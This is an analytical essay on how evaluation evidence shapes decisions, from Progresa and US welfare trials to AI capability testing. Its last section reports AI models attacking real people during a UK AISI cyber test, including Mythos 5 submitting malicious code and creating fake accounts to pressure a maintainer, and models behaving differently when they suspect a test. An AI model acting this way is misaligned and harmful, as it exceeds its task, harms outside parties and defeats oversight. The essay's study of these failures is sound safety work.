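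The government hired the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), a research organisation in Washington. For *Policy-Oriented Research Impact Assessment (PORIA) Case Study*, Behrman (2007) interviewed people involved, and most said it helped that IFPRI was an international body that nobody could dismiss as controlled by Mexican interests. The trial covered 506 villages. Families in 320 randomly chosen villages started receiving payments in May 1998, and those in the other 186 waited until November 1999. One interviewee remembered strong pressure to start paying families before the researchers had collected their baseline data, which would have spoiled the comparison.

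*Rolling Back Progresa* (Marquez-Padilla, Parker and Vogl, 2025) cites early estimates that Progresa raised middle school enrolment by 5 to 6 percentage points for boys and 7 to 9 points for girls.

In July 2000 Vicente Fox won the presidency for the opposition, after more than 70 years of rule by one party. Levy, quoted by Behrman, says that officials of the outgoing government presented the results directly to Fox and his transition team before the December handover. That month the new government decided to keep the programme, add 750,000 families and extend the school grants to high school. Lustig reports that the programme grew from 2.3 million to 4.2 million households under Fox, who renamed it Oportunidades.

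Progresa might have survived without the evaluation. Stopping payments to 2.3 million households would have been unpopular, and the new name let Fox claim some of the credit for continuing them. Some of the programme's allies also kept some influence, since its new director came from Gómez de León's team. Levy partly credits the good opinion of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, which approved a $1 billion loan for the expansion in January 2002. But the Inter-American Development Bank's staff had praised the evidence of the programme's effects, so its support was not independent of the evaluation.

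However, Lustig met Fox's social development minister early in the new administration and found her sceptical. There were strong rumours that the minister would replace Progresa with a charity-based scheme. Of the 33 people who answered Behrman's question about the programme's survival, 25 said that the evaluation had played an important part. But Behrman had worked on the evaluation, IFPRI paid for his study, and many of his interviewees had worked on the programme or its evaluation. Levy and Lustig were insiders too. These accounts make it likely that the evaluation helped, but they can't show that Fox would have ended the programme without it.

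Good results may not be enough to keep a programme running. IFPRI also published fairly positive evaluations of Food for Education, a programme in Bangladesh, but the country replaced it in 2003 after a change of government. The replacement was a cash programme much like Progresa, so the switch may have been a sensible use of evidence from elsewhere.

The other case is Progresa itself, which survived three changes of president. In February 2019, less than three months after Andrés Manuel López Obrador took office, the government announced its end. By then the programme supported about 7 million households and had far more evidence behind it than in 2000. Marquez-Padilla and colleagues estimate that ending it cut school enrolment among boys of high-school age by 12 percentage points in places where every household had been receiving payments, compared with places where none had. Total payments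 under the substitute programme were similar by the end of 2019, so the government did not save money, but households in the poorer half of localities received less than half of what they had before.

Favourable evidence probably did not decide the programme's fate in 2000, since a larger body of it failed to protect the programme in 2019. Fox's team heard the results before it had settled on an alternative, which may have mattered. By contrast, rumours about López Obrador's plans for the programme circulated from the time of his election, though he denied them at first.

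### The welfare-to-work experiments and the 1988 Act

In the United States, a 1981 law let states try out work programmes for people on Aid to Families with Dependent Children, then the main cash benefit for poor families. The Manpower Demonstration Research Corporation (MDRC), a non-profit, evaluated nine of these programmes, run at various times between 1982 and 1987. Each evaluation randomly assigned poor families to the programme or to a control group. Depending on the state, participants had to follow a structured job search, train, or work for a public agency in return for their benefits.

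The effects were small and often not statistically significant, but they were mostly in the same direction. Participants earned somewhat more and usually received less in benefits, and the government saved a little money. The San Diego trial, one of the best known, began in 1982, and its final report came out in February 1986.

Nobody could have planned the trials' good timing, because welfare reform looked unlikely when they started. Then the Democrats won the Senate in the 1986 elections, and Senator Moynihan, who had come to doubt the idea of a negative income tax, became chairman of the subcommittee responsible for welfare. MDRC had published almost all of its final reports by the time Congress considered the Family Support Act of 1988. The Act gave states money to set up work and training programmes and required them to enrol at least 20% of eligible recipients by 1995.

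The trial results were more useful in getting the bill passed than in shaping it. An aide to Moynihan who helped draft the bill recalled that the drafters had settled most of the key provisions on work programmes before considering the findings, which they then used to modify some of those provisions. The aide called the findings "powerful ammunition" against critics on both sides, and another congressional staff member said that earlier reformers had never had data showing what worked.

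Greenberg and Mandell consider whether the Act would have passed if the trials had found the programmes unmanageable, useless and expensive. They think Congress might well have rejected the bill, because its passage was uncertain and many people doubted that such programmes worked. For the negative income tax, they think different findings would probably not have changed the outcome, because its opponents objected on principle.

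This is a reasonable argument, but the evidence comes largely from staff who had worked on the reform, and even they describe limits to the influence of the research. The research made little difference to the minimum enrolment rates, or to an amendment that required 16 hours of community work from two-parent families, because key politicians had already made up their minds. Congress also passed the much tougher 1996 welfare law despite unwelcome research. According to Harvard Magazine's *Understanding Welfare Reform* (2004), a widely cited study published just before the vote predicted that the law would push a million children into poverty. However, that study was a forecast, which is easier to dismiss than a trial.

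MDRC's results also faced little challenge in 1988. MDRC had evaluated all nine programmes with nearly identical methods, and its president, Judith Gueron, explained the findings almost alone. This consistency made its message easier to use, but Congress was relying on findings that outsiders had barely checked. MDRC did not have to share its data, so no outsider had reanalysed the results before the vote. By contrast, four separate teams had evaluated the income experiments, and critics were already reworking the data while Congress debated Carter's plan.

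States later designed their own programmes under the federal rules, and the measured effects seem to have mattered less in those decisions. Greenberg, Mandell and Onstott (2000), in *The dissemination and utilization of welfare-to-work experiments in state policymaking*, surveyed state officials by telephone about three other well-known experiments, in California, New York and Florida. The officials knew about all three, but none decisively affected policy. The Californian and New York experiments seem to have had some subtler influence. Officials cared much more about how the programmes ran in practice than about their measured effects. They also wanted to know whether a policy made sense on its face, could get federal permission and would avoid serious political resistance.

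### How strong the evidence on timing is

Progresa and the 1988 Act are famous because the policies survived or passed, so they can't show how often timely results fail to change decisions. Greenberg and Mandell complained that research on this subject was largely case studies, which are weak evidence of causes, and surveys whose questions were too general. The evidence that timing matters still comes mostly from case studies.

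Rao's comparison of cash-transfer evaluations with later spending comes closest to measuring the effect of timing. It found that results predicted spending only if they were available within about four years. But the delays weren't assigned at random, and governments that produce results quickly may also pay more attention to them. A better test would be to send the same finding to similar offices at randomly chosen times, some before the annual budget and some after, and compare what they do.

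### Speed and precision

Evaluators who want to be on time often have to report before they are sure. Whether they should wait depends on the chance that the decision will still be open. In the earlier value-of-information example, the official gave the policy a 60% chance of working. A perfect evaluation was worth 40 to that official, and one that was right 80% of the time was worth 8. If only the less accurate one can be ready before the vote, waiting for the perfect one makes sense only if there is more than a 20% chance that officials will still be deciding, or will decide again, when it is ready.

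An early result can also be too unreliable to be useful. If it were right less than 75% of the time, this official should adopt the policy whatever it showed. Early results can be misleading as well as imprecise, as the premature ones from New Jersey were. Evaluators can often publish both an early result and a final one, but a mistake in the early one may shape the debate before they correct it.

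Progresa's designers accepted a different limitation. The control villages joined after 18 months, so the government had results for the 2000 handover, but the trial could not measure the programme's full long-run effect. Araujo and Macours (2021), in *Education, Income and Mobility*, traced children from the original villages 20 years later. Among those who had been about to leave primary school in 1998, people from the villages that started first earned 16% more in their early thirties than people from the control villages. That difference reflects only the effect of the 18-month head start. To estimate the effect of growing up with Progresa, researchers have had to compare places and age groups that were not randomly assigned.

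The designers probably made the right choice. Fox's team had to decide within months, and enrolment figures were enough to show that the programme was achieving some of its aims. The full paper on adult earnings came out two years after the programme had ended, although a Spanish version existed in 2018.

The trade-off is easier to manage when the date of a decision is known in advance. Federal welfare funding was due to expire on 1 October 2002. That June, MDRC published Berlin's *What Works in Welfare Reform* (2002), which summarised existing evidence for the debate over renewal. Evaluators can also report early on how a programme runs, because this doesn't take years of follow-up. The state officials found this information more useful than the programme's measured effects.

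If nobody knows when a decision will be made, evaluators can only keep their results ready and hope they stay true. The San Diego findings were still useful to Congress more than two years after the final report, but AISI's negative result on the "Cooling Tower" simulation was out of date after about a month.

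## Why tested policies often do less at scale

A trial result can mislead officials even when it reaches them in time, because a policy often does less across a whole country than it did in the trial. The possible reasons have different remedies. Officials who distrust a published estimate can look for larger trials, but a ministry that doubts its own ability to deliver the policy has to test it with its own staff.

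### How an effect of 8 becomes 1.8

Suppose a tutoring programme raises the test scores of responsive pupils by 10 points and does nothing for the others. Its average effect is then:

average effect = 10 × r × d

Here r is the share of pupils who are responsive, and d is the share the programme reaches. In the trial, 80% of pupils are responsive and all of them get the tutoring, so the average effect is 8 points. When the government offers the programme to everyone, only 30% of pupils are responsive, and the average effect falls to 3 points. If local offices deliver the tutoring to only 60% of pupils, it falls further, to 1.8 points. That is less than a quarter of the average effect in the trial, although the tutoring still adds 10 points for each responsive pupil who receives it.

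The figure of 1.8 assumes that the offices miss responsive and unresponsive pupils at the same rate. If the 60% of pupils they reach include all the responsive ones, the effect stays at 3, and if they include none, it falls to zero. An official therefore needs to know which pupils the offices miss, as well as how many.

The formula leaves out two other problems. The 8-point result may have been partly luck, and a large programme may change wages or staffing so that even responsive pupils gain less than 10 points.

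### Flattering results in journals

Trials are more likely to appear in journals if the policy they tested worked. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) examines how much this matters by comparing published trials of nudges with the complete records of two American nudge units, the Behavioural Insights Team's North American office and OES.

| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
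| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Participants | 505,337 | over 23 million |
| Median size of a treatment group | 484 | 10,006 |
| Average result in the control group | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Average effect of a nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

The difference in trial size helps explain the difference in effects. A typical published trial was so small that only an estimate of at least about 4.4 percentage points would be statistically significant. For a typical nudge-unit trial, the threshold was about 0.6 points. If a nudge's true effect is 1.4 points, a typical published trial can find a significant benefit only by overstating the effect at least threefold.

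Small trials distort the average only when some go unpublished, because otherwise the unlucky results would balance the lucky ones. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that researchers and journals were a tenth as likely to write up and publish a trial if its result was not significant. Correcting for this reduces the average effect in the journals from 8.7 points to 3.9, which closes about two thirds of the gap. Most of the rest comes from the kinds of nudges tested. For example, academics more often approached people in person, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails.

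The correction is rough, because the corrected average has a standard error of 1.9 points and could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to more than 7. The nudge units also did not repeat the published trials, and some of the published successes may be good ideas that would work elsewhere.

If this account is right, the average effect of a nudge was always below 8.7 points, and nudges did not become less effective when governments adopted them. People who relied on the journals expected too much. When DellaVigna and Linos asked for forecasts of the nudge units' results, the median academic predicted an effect of 4 points and the median practitioner predicted 1.95.

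### Unusual places

A large, honestly reported trial can still mislead if it takes place somewhere unusual. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 government documents to trace the 633 policy experiments mentioned earlier, which began between 1980 and 2020. In 81% of them, the places that took part were richer on average than those that did not. With random selection, the figure would have been about 50%.

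The commission that coordinates many of the experiments asks for "fairly representative" sites. But local leaders who took part in a successful experiment were 22% more likely to be promoted, and cities joined more experiments when their leaders had more to gain from promotion. Ministries also assigned 29% more experiments to a province after the appointment of a new minister who had once worked there. Wang and Yang estimate that such incentives account for nearly half of the tilt towards richer places.

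Local governments also tried harder during an experiment. They spent about 5% more on the policy area being tested, and other places did not raise their spending similarly when the policy became national. The experiments therefore measured the combined effect of the policy, extra money and an ambitious local leader.

Wang and Yang estimate that the effects on local economic growth were 74% smaller once the policies spread beyond the experimental sites. That figure is probably too high. Growth is a noisy measure, and noise in the early estimates makes them seem worse at predicting the later ones than they are. The government also chose which policies to extend, and some of those must have looked good by luck. The direction of the result is more credible than its size, because the richer sites and the extra spending would both make a policy look better than it is.

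The central government does not seem to have accounted for these advantages. Some counties received windfalls from land sales during an experiment, for reasons unrelated to the policy being tested. Doubling a county's land revenue made the policy 2.9 percentage points more likely to become national.

Medical trials have a similar problem. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation to clear a hardened artery in the neck, using only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) reports that use of the operation nearly doubled after the trials found it relatively effective. Death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better with drugs.

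Trial sites are not always so unrepresentative. Wang and Yang cite Gechter and Meager, who found little bias from the choice of sites in trials of conditional cash transfers and small loans.

### Different recipients

Even within one area, an organisation may start with the people most likely to respond. Allcott could study this closely because the American company Opower had tested nearly the same letter 111 times. The letter compared a household's energy use with its neighbours' and gave tips for saving energy. The trials covered 8.6 million households served by 58 electricity companies.

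The letters cut electricity use by about 1.7% at the first ten sites and by 1.26% at the next 101. Allcott tested whether detailed data on 508,000 households at the early sites could have predicted the smaller effect. Adjusting for differences between households did not help, and one method predicted a larger effect at the later sites because more of their homes had electric heating. The predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, an error worth $560 million to $920 million a year in electricity if the whole country received the letters.

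Part of the decline happened within companies. Many first wrote to heavy users, who had more electricity to save, and then to other customers. Each new group saved 0.09 points less than the one before. The rest of the decline came from differences between companies. The early ones tended to serve richer areas with stronger environmental views, where people responded more. For-profit companies mostly joined later, and their customers responded less. But the characteristics Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline between early and late sites, so an official with the same data could not have corrected for most of it.

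The companies had good reason to start with heavy users, since this saved the most electricity per letter, but it would be a mistake to expect the same savings from everyone else. Allcott shows that a fairly small number of randomly chosen sites would have predicted the overall average better than a larger number of sites that volunteered. A government that plans to extend a programme nationally can often choose its test sites at random, though it may have to include some reluctant ones.

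Before Opower adopted the idea, researchers had tested it by hanging similar comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb. The effects in that academic experiment were three to six times as large as those at Opower's first ten sites.

### Weaker delivery

Opower's letters were much the same everywhere, but most public services depend on the people who provide them. In Kenya, researchers studied contract teachers, whom schools hire on short-term contracts in addition to their regular staff. J-PAL describes a trial in 192 government primary schools, with the charity World Vision Kenya and the education ministry among the partners. The researchers randomly assigned some schools to receive a teacher through the charity and others through the government.

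Pupils' test scores rose when the charity ran the programme but did not change when the government ran it. In *Scaling Up What Works*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues found that the charity succeeded in a wide range of settings, so its result did not depend on a few easy schools. They attribute the government's failure to implementation problems and to political forces set off by the programme's expansion.

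This is stronger evidence than comparing a small pilot with a later national programme, where the schools, pupils and year would all differ. Here the main difference was who ran the programme. An official who had seen only the charity's results would have had good evidence that contract teachers can work, but very little about what would happen if the ministry hired them. The cause of the failure is less certain, because the researchers did not randomly assign late payments, poor supervision or political opposition.

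Delivery can also weaken when the same ministry stays in charge. This happened with the Dominican school videos, which reached 83% of schools in the trial but about 37% afterwards. If the videos help only pupils who see them, that drop would cut their average effect by more than half.

Tighter central control does not always help. Luo, Wang and Yang studied millions of Chinese policy documents from 2004 to 2020 for *Laboratories of Autocracy* (2026) and found that a turn towards central control after 2013 left local governments less room to adapt policies, often at an economic cost. A ministry that insists on an exact copy of the trial may get the policy delivered more widely but in a form that suits local conditions less well.

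### Staffing and prices

Some effects of a policy appear only at large scale. In the late 1980s, Tennessee's Student-Teacher Achievement Ratio (STAR) experiment found that much smaller classes in the early grades raised pupils' achievement. *Class Size and Student Outcomes* (Chingos, 2012) reports that laws to limit class sizes then became popular with American states. California spent more than $1 billion a year to cut early-grade classes from 30 pupils to 20. Florida limited class sizes in every grade, including those STAR had not tested.

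Cutting class sizes from 30 pupils to 20 requires 50% more teachers, so a school with 600 pupils in the affected grades needs 30 teachers instead of 20. A few schools in a trial can find good teachers without much effect on anyone else, but California needed thousands of new teachers soon after passing its class-size law in 1996. *Class Size Reduction, Teacher Quality, and Academic Achievement* (Jepsen and Rivkin, 2002) points out that this hiring was a particular risk for schools in poor areas, which already struggled to recruit.

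Jepsen and Rivkin used year-to-year changes in class size to separate the effect of smaller classes from that of the new teachers. These changes came partly from the law and partly from ordinary shifts in enrolment. They report in *What is the Tradeoff Between Smaller Classes and Teacher Quality?* that smaller classes raised third-grade scores in reading and mathematics, especially for pupils from poorer families. But average teacher quality seems to have fallen in schools with mostly black pupils, which cancelled part, and in some cases all, of the benefit there.

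Tennessee's finding was correct, and smaller classes helped in California too, other things being equal. But California's policy also changed who was teaching, and the new teachers' inexperience harmed students' learning. The Californian evidence is weaker than a randomised trial, and some of the harm may have faded as those teachers gained experience. Even so, a state that had thought about recruitment could have introduced smaller classes over several years, or started with the schools that needed them most.

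A larger trial of the usual kind would not have revealed the problem. If researchers randomly assign schools within one city, the schools with smaller classes may hire teachers away from the control schools. Scores in the control schools then fall, and the policy looks better than it is. To avoid this, researchers would have to randomly assign whole areas with separate pools of teachers, which is expensive and leaves few areas to compare. Trials of job training have the same problem if trainees take jobs that other applicants would have got.

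### A programme that researchers redesigned for government

These problems do not always defeat a policy. Pratham, an Indian education charity, developed Teaching at the Right Level, in which teachers group children by what they can already do instead of following the syllabus for their age. Earlier trials had shown that it worked very well when staff carried it out properly. *From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies* (Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues) describes how Pratham and the researchers tried to bring it into ordinary government schools. Several designs had no effect there, and the team used those failures to plan the next versions.

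*Mainstreaming an Effective Intervention* (Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) reports that two later versions succeeded. In Haryana, government teachers used the method during an hour set aside for it, with help from government staff whom Pratham had trained. Language scores rose by 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. In Uttar Pradesh, Pratham's volunteers ran intensive "learning camps" in schools for 40 days, with another 10 days in the summer. Scores there rose by 0.70 standard deviations, enough to move the same pupil to about the 76th percentile.

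Only the Haryana version shows that a government's own teachers could make the method work, and its effect was much smaller. The states, the pupils and the amount of teaching also differed, so the gap between the two results does not measure how much government delivery reduces the effect. But a minister who asks ordinary teachers to reproduce the 0.70 will probably get a smaller effect.

The programme's history also shows that a method that fails at scale may still work in another form. If the researchers had stopped after the first failures in government schools, they might have concluded that the method could not work there. Instead, they kept testing and found a version that did. This took years of cooperation between a charity, researchers and state governments, and most tested policies do not get that much attention.

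### Good reasons and excuses

An official who says "it won't work at scale" may be right, but this doubt justifies rejecting a policy only if the benefit likely to be lost at scale is large enough to change the decision. The policy in the earlier example costs 100 and yields 300 if it works. If a trial has shown that it works, it is still worth adopting as long as it keeps more than a third of its benefit at scale.

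If the benefit shrinks by about a quarter, as Opower's savings did, the policy yields about 225 at a cost of 100, and the official should adopt it. A 74% reduction, which Wang and Yang estimate for China, would leave 78, too little to justify adoption. In the tutoring example, the fall from 8 points to 3 would leave a benefit of 112.5, just above the cost. The further fall to 1.8 would leave 67.5, which would exceed the cost only if that also fell, for example to 60 because fewer pupils received tutoring.

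How much officials doubt a trial's result should also depend on whether adopting the policy means expanding it. Bold and colleagues' results are a good reason for a ministry not to hire thousands of contract teachers on the strength of a charity's trial. But they are a poor reason for a US city to drop a reminder it has just tested, because the city tested it on its own residents through its normal channels and could continue without hiring anyone or expanding anything. The city might still have other reasons to stop.

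Officials sometimes reject a trial from elsewhere and rely on local figures, such as results from before and after a policy began. In Allcott's analysis of the Opower data, randomised results from other sites predicted a site's true effect better than non-randomised estimates from the site itself. This may not hold for policies that vary more from place to place than a standard letter, but officials who dismiss trials from elsewhere should be at least as suspicious of weak local evidence.

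An official who sincerely doubts that a policy will work at scale can usually test that doubt. A ministry worried about delivery can have its own staff run the policy in a few randomly chosen districts, and one worried about recruitment can start with a single region and see who applies. An official who refuses both the policy and a cheap test of it probably has some other objection. There are exceptions, because tests take time and some policies are hard to withdraw once people depend on them.

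China's reform of county finances shows what such testing can reveal. The reform let provinces deal directly with counties, bypassing the level of government between them. The first counties to try it were much richer than average, and their economies benefited. When the experiment spread to poorer counties, growth there suffered. Wang and Yang estimate that a national version would have had no net effect, with some counties gaining and others losing. The government ended the experiment in 2015, after more than ten rounds in 1,246 counties, and did not extend the reform nationwide. On this evidence the decision was right, though the government may have made it for other reasons.

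## Whether AI capability tests predict what happens outside the test

Social policies usually have smaller effects at scale than in trials, so officials know in which direction to correct the result. A capability evaluation can be wrong in either direction. It understates danger if the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, somebody later builds better tools for the model, or the model behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested. It overstates danger if the tasks were easier than real ones, nobody was defending the target, or the test left out practical steps such as finding materials or opening accounts.

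### The chain from score to harm

For someone to do harm with an AI model, several things must happen in turn. The model must be able to do the task, and the attacker must get past its protections. The attacker must then turn the model's help into action, get through the target's defences and cause real damage. If each probability below assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, one attacker's chance of causing harm is:

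chance of harm = capability × access × user × target × result

Suppose these probabilities are 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The attacker then has a 1.35% chance of causing harm, even though the model does the task 90% of the time. If 100 such attackers try independently, there is about a 74% chance that at least one succeeds, and neither figure can be calculated from the test score alone.

| Link | Question | Evidence that covers it |
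|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the model do the task? | Capability evaluations |
| Access | Can the attacker get past the protections, or find a model without them? | Safeguard tests |
| User | Can the attacker put the model's help to use? | Human uplift trials |
| Target | Can the attack get through real defences? | Simulations, if they include active defenders |
| Result | How much damage follows? | Records of real incidents |

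Nobody has a reliable way to link these pieces of evidence. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry and government. Its list of work still to do includes finding ways to connect AI capabilities to what happens in cybersecurity and society.

Dangerous abilities also become easier to access with time, because open-weight models catch up with closed ones and users can remove the open-weight models' protections. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model is about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models were six to seven months earlier (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Some of the scores behind this estimate come from only a few tests, but if the estimate is roughly right, strong protections on a closed model keep a dangerous ability out of general reach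 for months rather than years.

### Elicitation gaps

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argued that a test can show the least a model can do but never the most. In its main example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type in a cybersecurity test. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

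Even without new tools, an attacker may succeed at a task the model failed in testing by trying more times. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 90% chance of failing all ten attempts in a test. An attacker who makes 300 independent attempts with the same model has a 95% chance of at least one success. A defender might notice the first few failures, so repeated attempts matter most for work that an attacker can do in private, such as searching a copy of a program for flaws.

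AI models also make elicitation mistakes when they run the tests. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It gave them so few tokens that 22% of runs returned no answer, then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

Human uplift trials test whether people perform a task better with an AI model's help. Early trials had as few as 8 to 10 participants. Two larger studies from 2026 had very different results, even though they used AI models of about the same generation.

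*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on hard computer-based problems relevant to biological weapons. Novices who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so that comparison probably favors the novices.

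*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help carries over to physical work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their safety filters, and assessors scored the work without knowing who had used AI.

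In the AI group, 4 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few finishers, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, though this gap could be due to chance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

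The models' answers seem to have been less useful in the laboratory than in the computer-based tests. People in the AI group asked for their first materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. An official who had seen only the computer-based results would have expected AI to make a much larger difference in the laboratory.

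The computer-based results could also understate how much AI could help an attacker. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did using them, so a more practised user could have got more out of them. Safeguards were not much of an obstacle, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. The laboratory trial tested people working alone with models that are now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about a trained biologist, a team, or anyone using a model from late 2026.

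### Benchmarks and real work

Ordinary office work shows a similar gap between test scores and performance, which researchers can measure safely. Epoch AI, which combines the results of many standard tests into one index of capability, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work in October 2026, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model had about the same background information as a new employee and one attempt per task. The two leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, each met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye point out that Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work, so the score does not mean the models were 65% of the way to doing the job.

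Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 scored about the same on the index, but Astra averaged 65% on the real tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. If this round was as small as the first, some of that gap could be due to chance.

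An index can also hide real differences because it is an average. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering, however, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A regulator who relied on the overall score could treat two models as equally dangerous when one was much better at the task that mattered.

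Poor performance on real work may not last long. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. At launch, the best AI agent's rate was 2.5%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The newer models also had better scaffolding, so part of the rise may come from better elicitation rather than more capable models.

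### AISI's July 2026 test

In July 2026, one of UK AISI's tests accidentally extended beyond its simulated network. AISI had given several models a capture-the-flag task, with internet access on and some safety filters off. Its *Incident Report*, published that August, reported that a model acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, did this in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, as iTnews reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

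The attack reached a real target and failed there, an outcome that a simulation without defenders can't show. Nobody had asked Mythos 5 to attack the maintainer, so the attack also revealed the model's propensity, or what it tends to do when it has a choice, which a capability evaluation does not measure.

AISI says the test conditions do not reflect how customers use Mythos 5. That is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic gives invited security organisations the model without the safety filters in the public version, Fable 5.

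*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI then replayed the incident with a simulated internet. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 just before the attack and edited the summary of its earlier work that it was using, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples after the researchers added an explicit instruction not to. Asking a model whether an action is wrong is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will take that action.

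The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether other models would behave this way. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model stopped, they read its written reasoning to find out why.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
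| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Every scenario behind Mythos 5's 60% figure began after the model had failed at its assignment, which gave it a reason to look for another way to complete the task. The figure therefore doesn't predict how often the model would attack someone in normal use. In the original test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of any kind in only 21% of its runs.

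The two scores of 0% also mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack seemed too difficult, so it might go further if an attack were easier. Opus 5.5 gave a better reason for stopping, but it may have behaved well because it suspected a test.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. A model may behave better than it would outside the test if it recognises that its conduct is being tested, or worse if it concludes that it is in a simulation, where its actions seem to harm no one real.

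Both problems affected AISI's scenarios. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible test of its conduct in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were safer or just better at recognising tests. AISI and Anthropic disagree about which is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). More tests that the models can recognise will not settle the question, but evidence from ordinary use or from much more realistic tests might.

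In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, the model's reasoning included the correct statement that its tool results were fabricated, so its attack rate of 32% might have been lower on the real internet.

However, a model can be wrong about being in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. That seems right, though such behaviour is better evidence of what a model might do than of how often it would do it.

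### How the 2024 argument has held up

Barnett and Thiergart, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made three further claims in 2024:

- Tests could rule out misuse only if the testers were better than attackers at finding dangerous uses.
- Testers could not count on seeing warning signs before a dangerous ability appeared.
- No method could reliably measure what a model would do when acting on its own, partly because it might recognise the test.

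They thought more thorough testing could not overcome these limits, except perhaps for misuse. In *The Evals Gap* (2024), Apollo Research, which tests AI models, agreed that the existing tests were too few and too weak to support major decisions, but argued that more money, people and time would fix this.

Apollo's view has held up better on misuse. The laboratory trial put a rough upper limit on how much mid-2025 models helped one kind of user, and for misuse that matters more than the models' theoretical maximum capability. AISI also tests models with their safeguards removed, and most attackers can't get such a model until an open-weight one is equally capable. But no trial has shown what the most skilled attackers could do, and Barnett and Thiergart's doubts about whether evaluators can match a hostile state still apply.

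The evidence is mixed on whether a model's reasoning can warn of worse behaviour in later models. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's scenarios, mostly because of practical barriers. OpenAI's next two models tried at rates of 7% and 32%, and AISI thinks their greater ability may partly explain the rise. Someone reading GPT-5.5's reasoning might have predicted this. But Mythos 5 reasoned the same way, which would have suggested a further rise at Anthropic, and the rate for Mythos 5.1 was close to zero.

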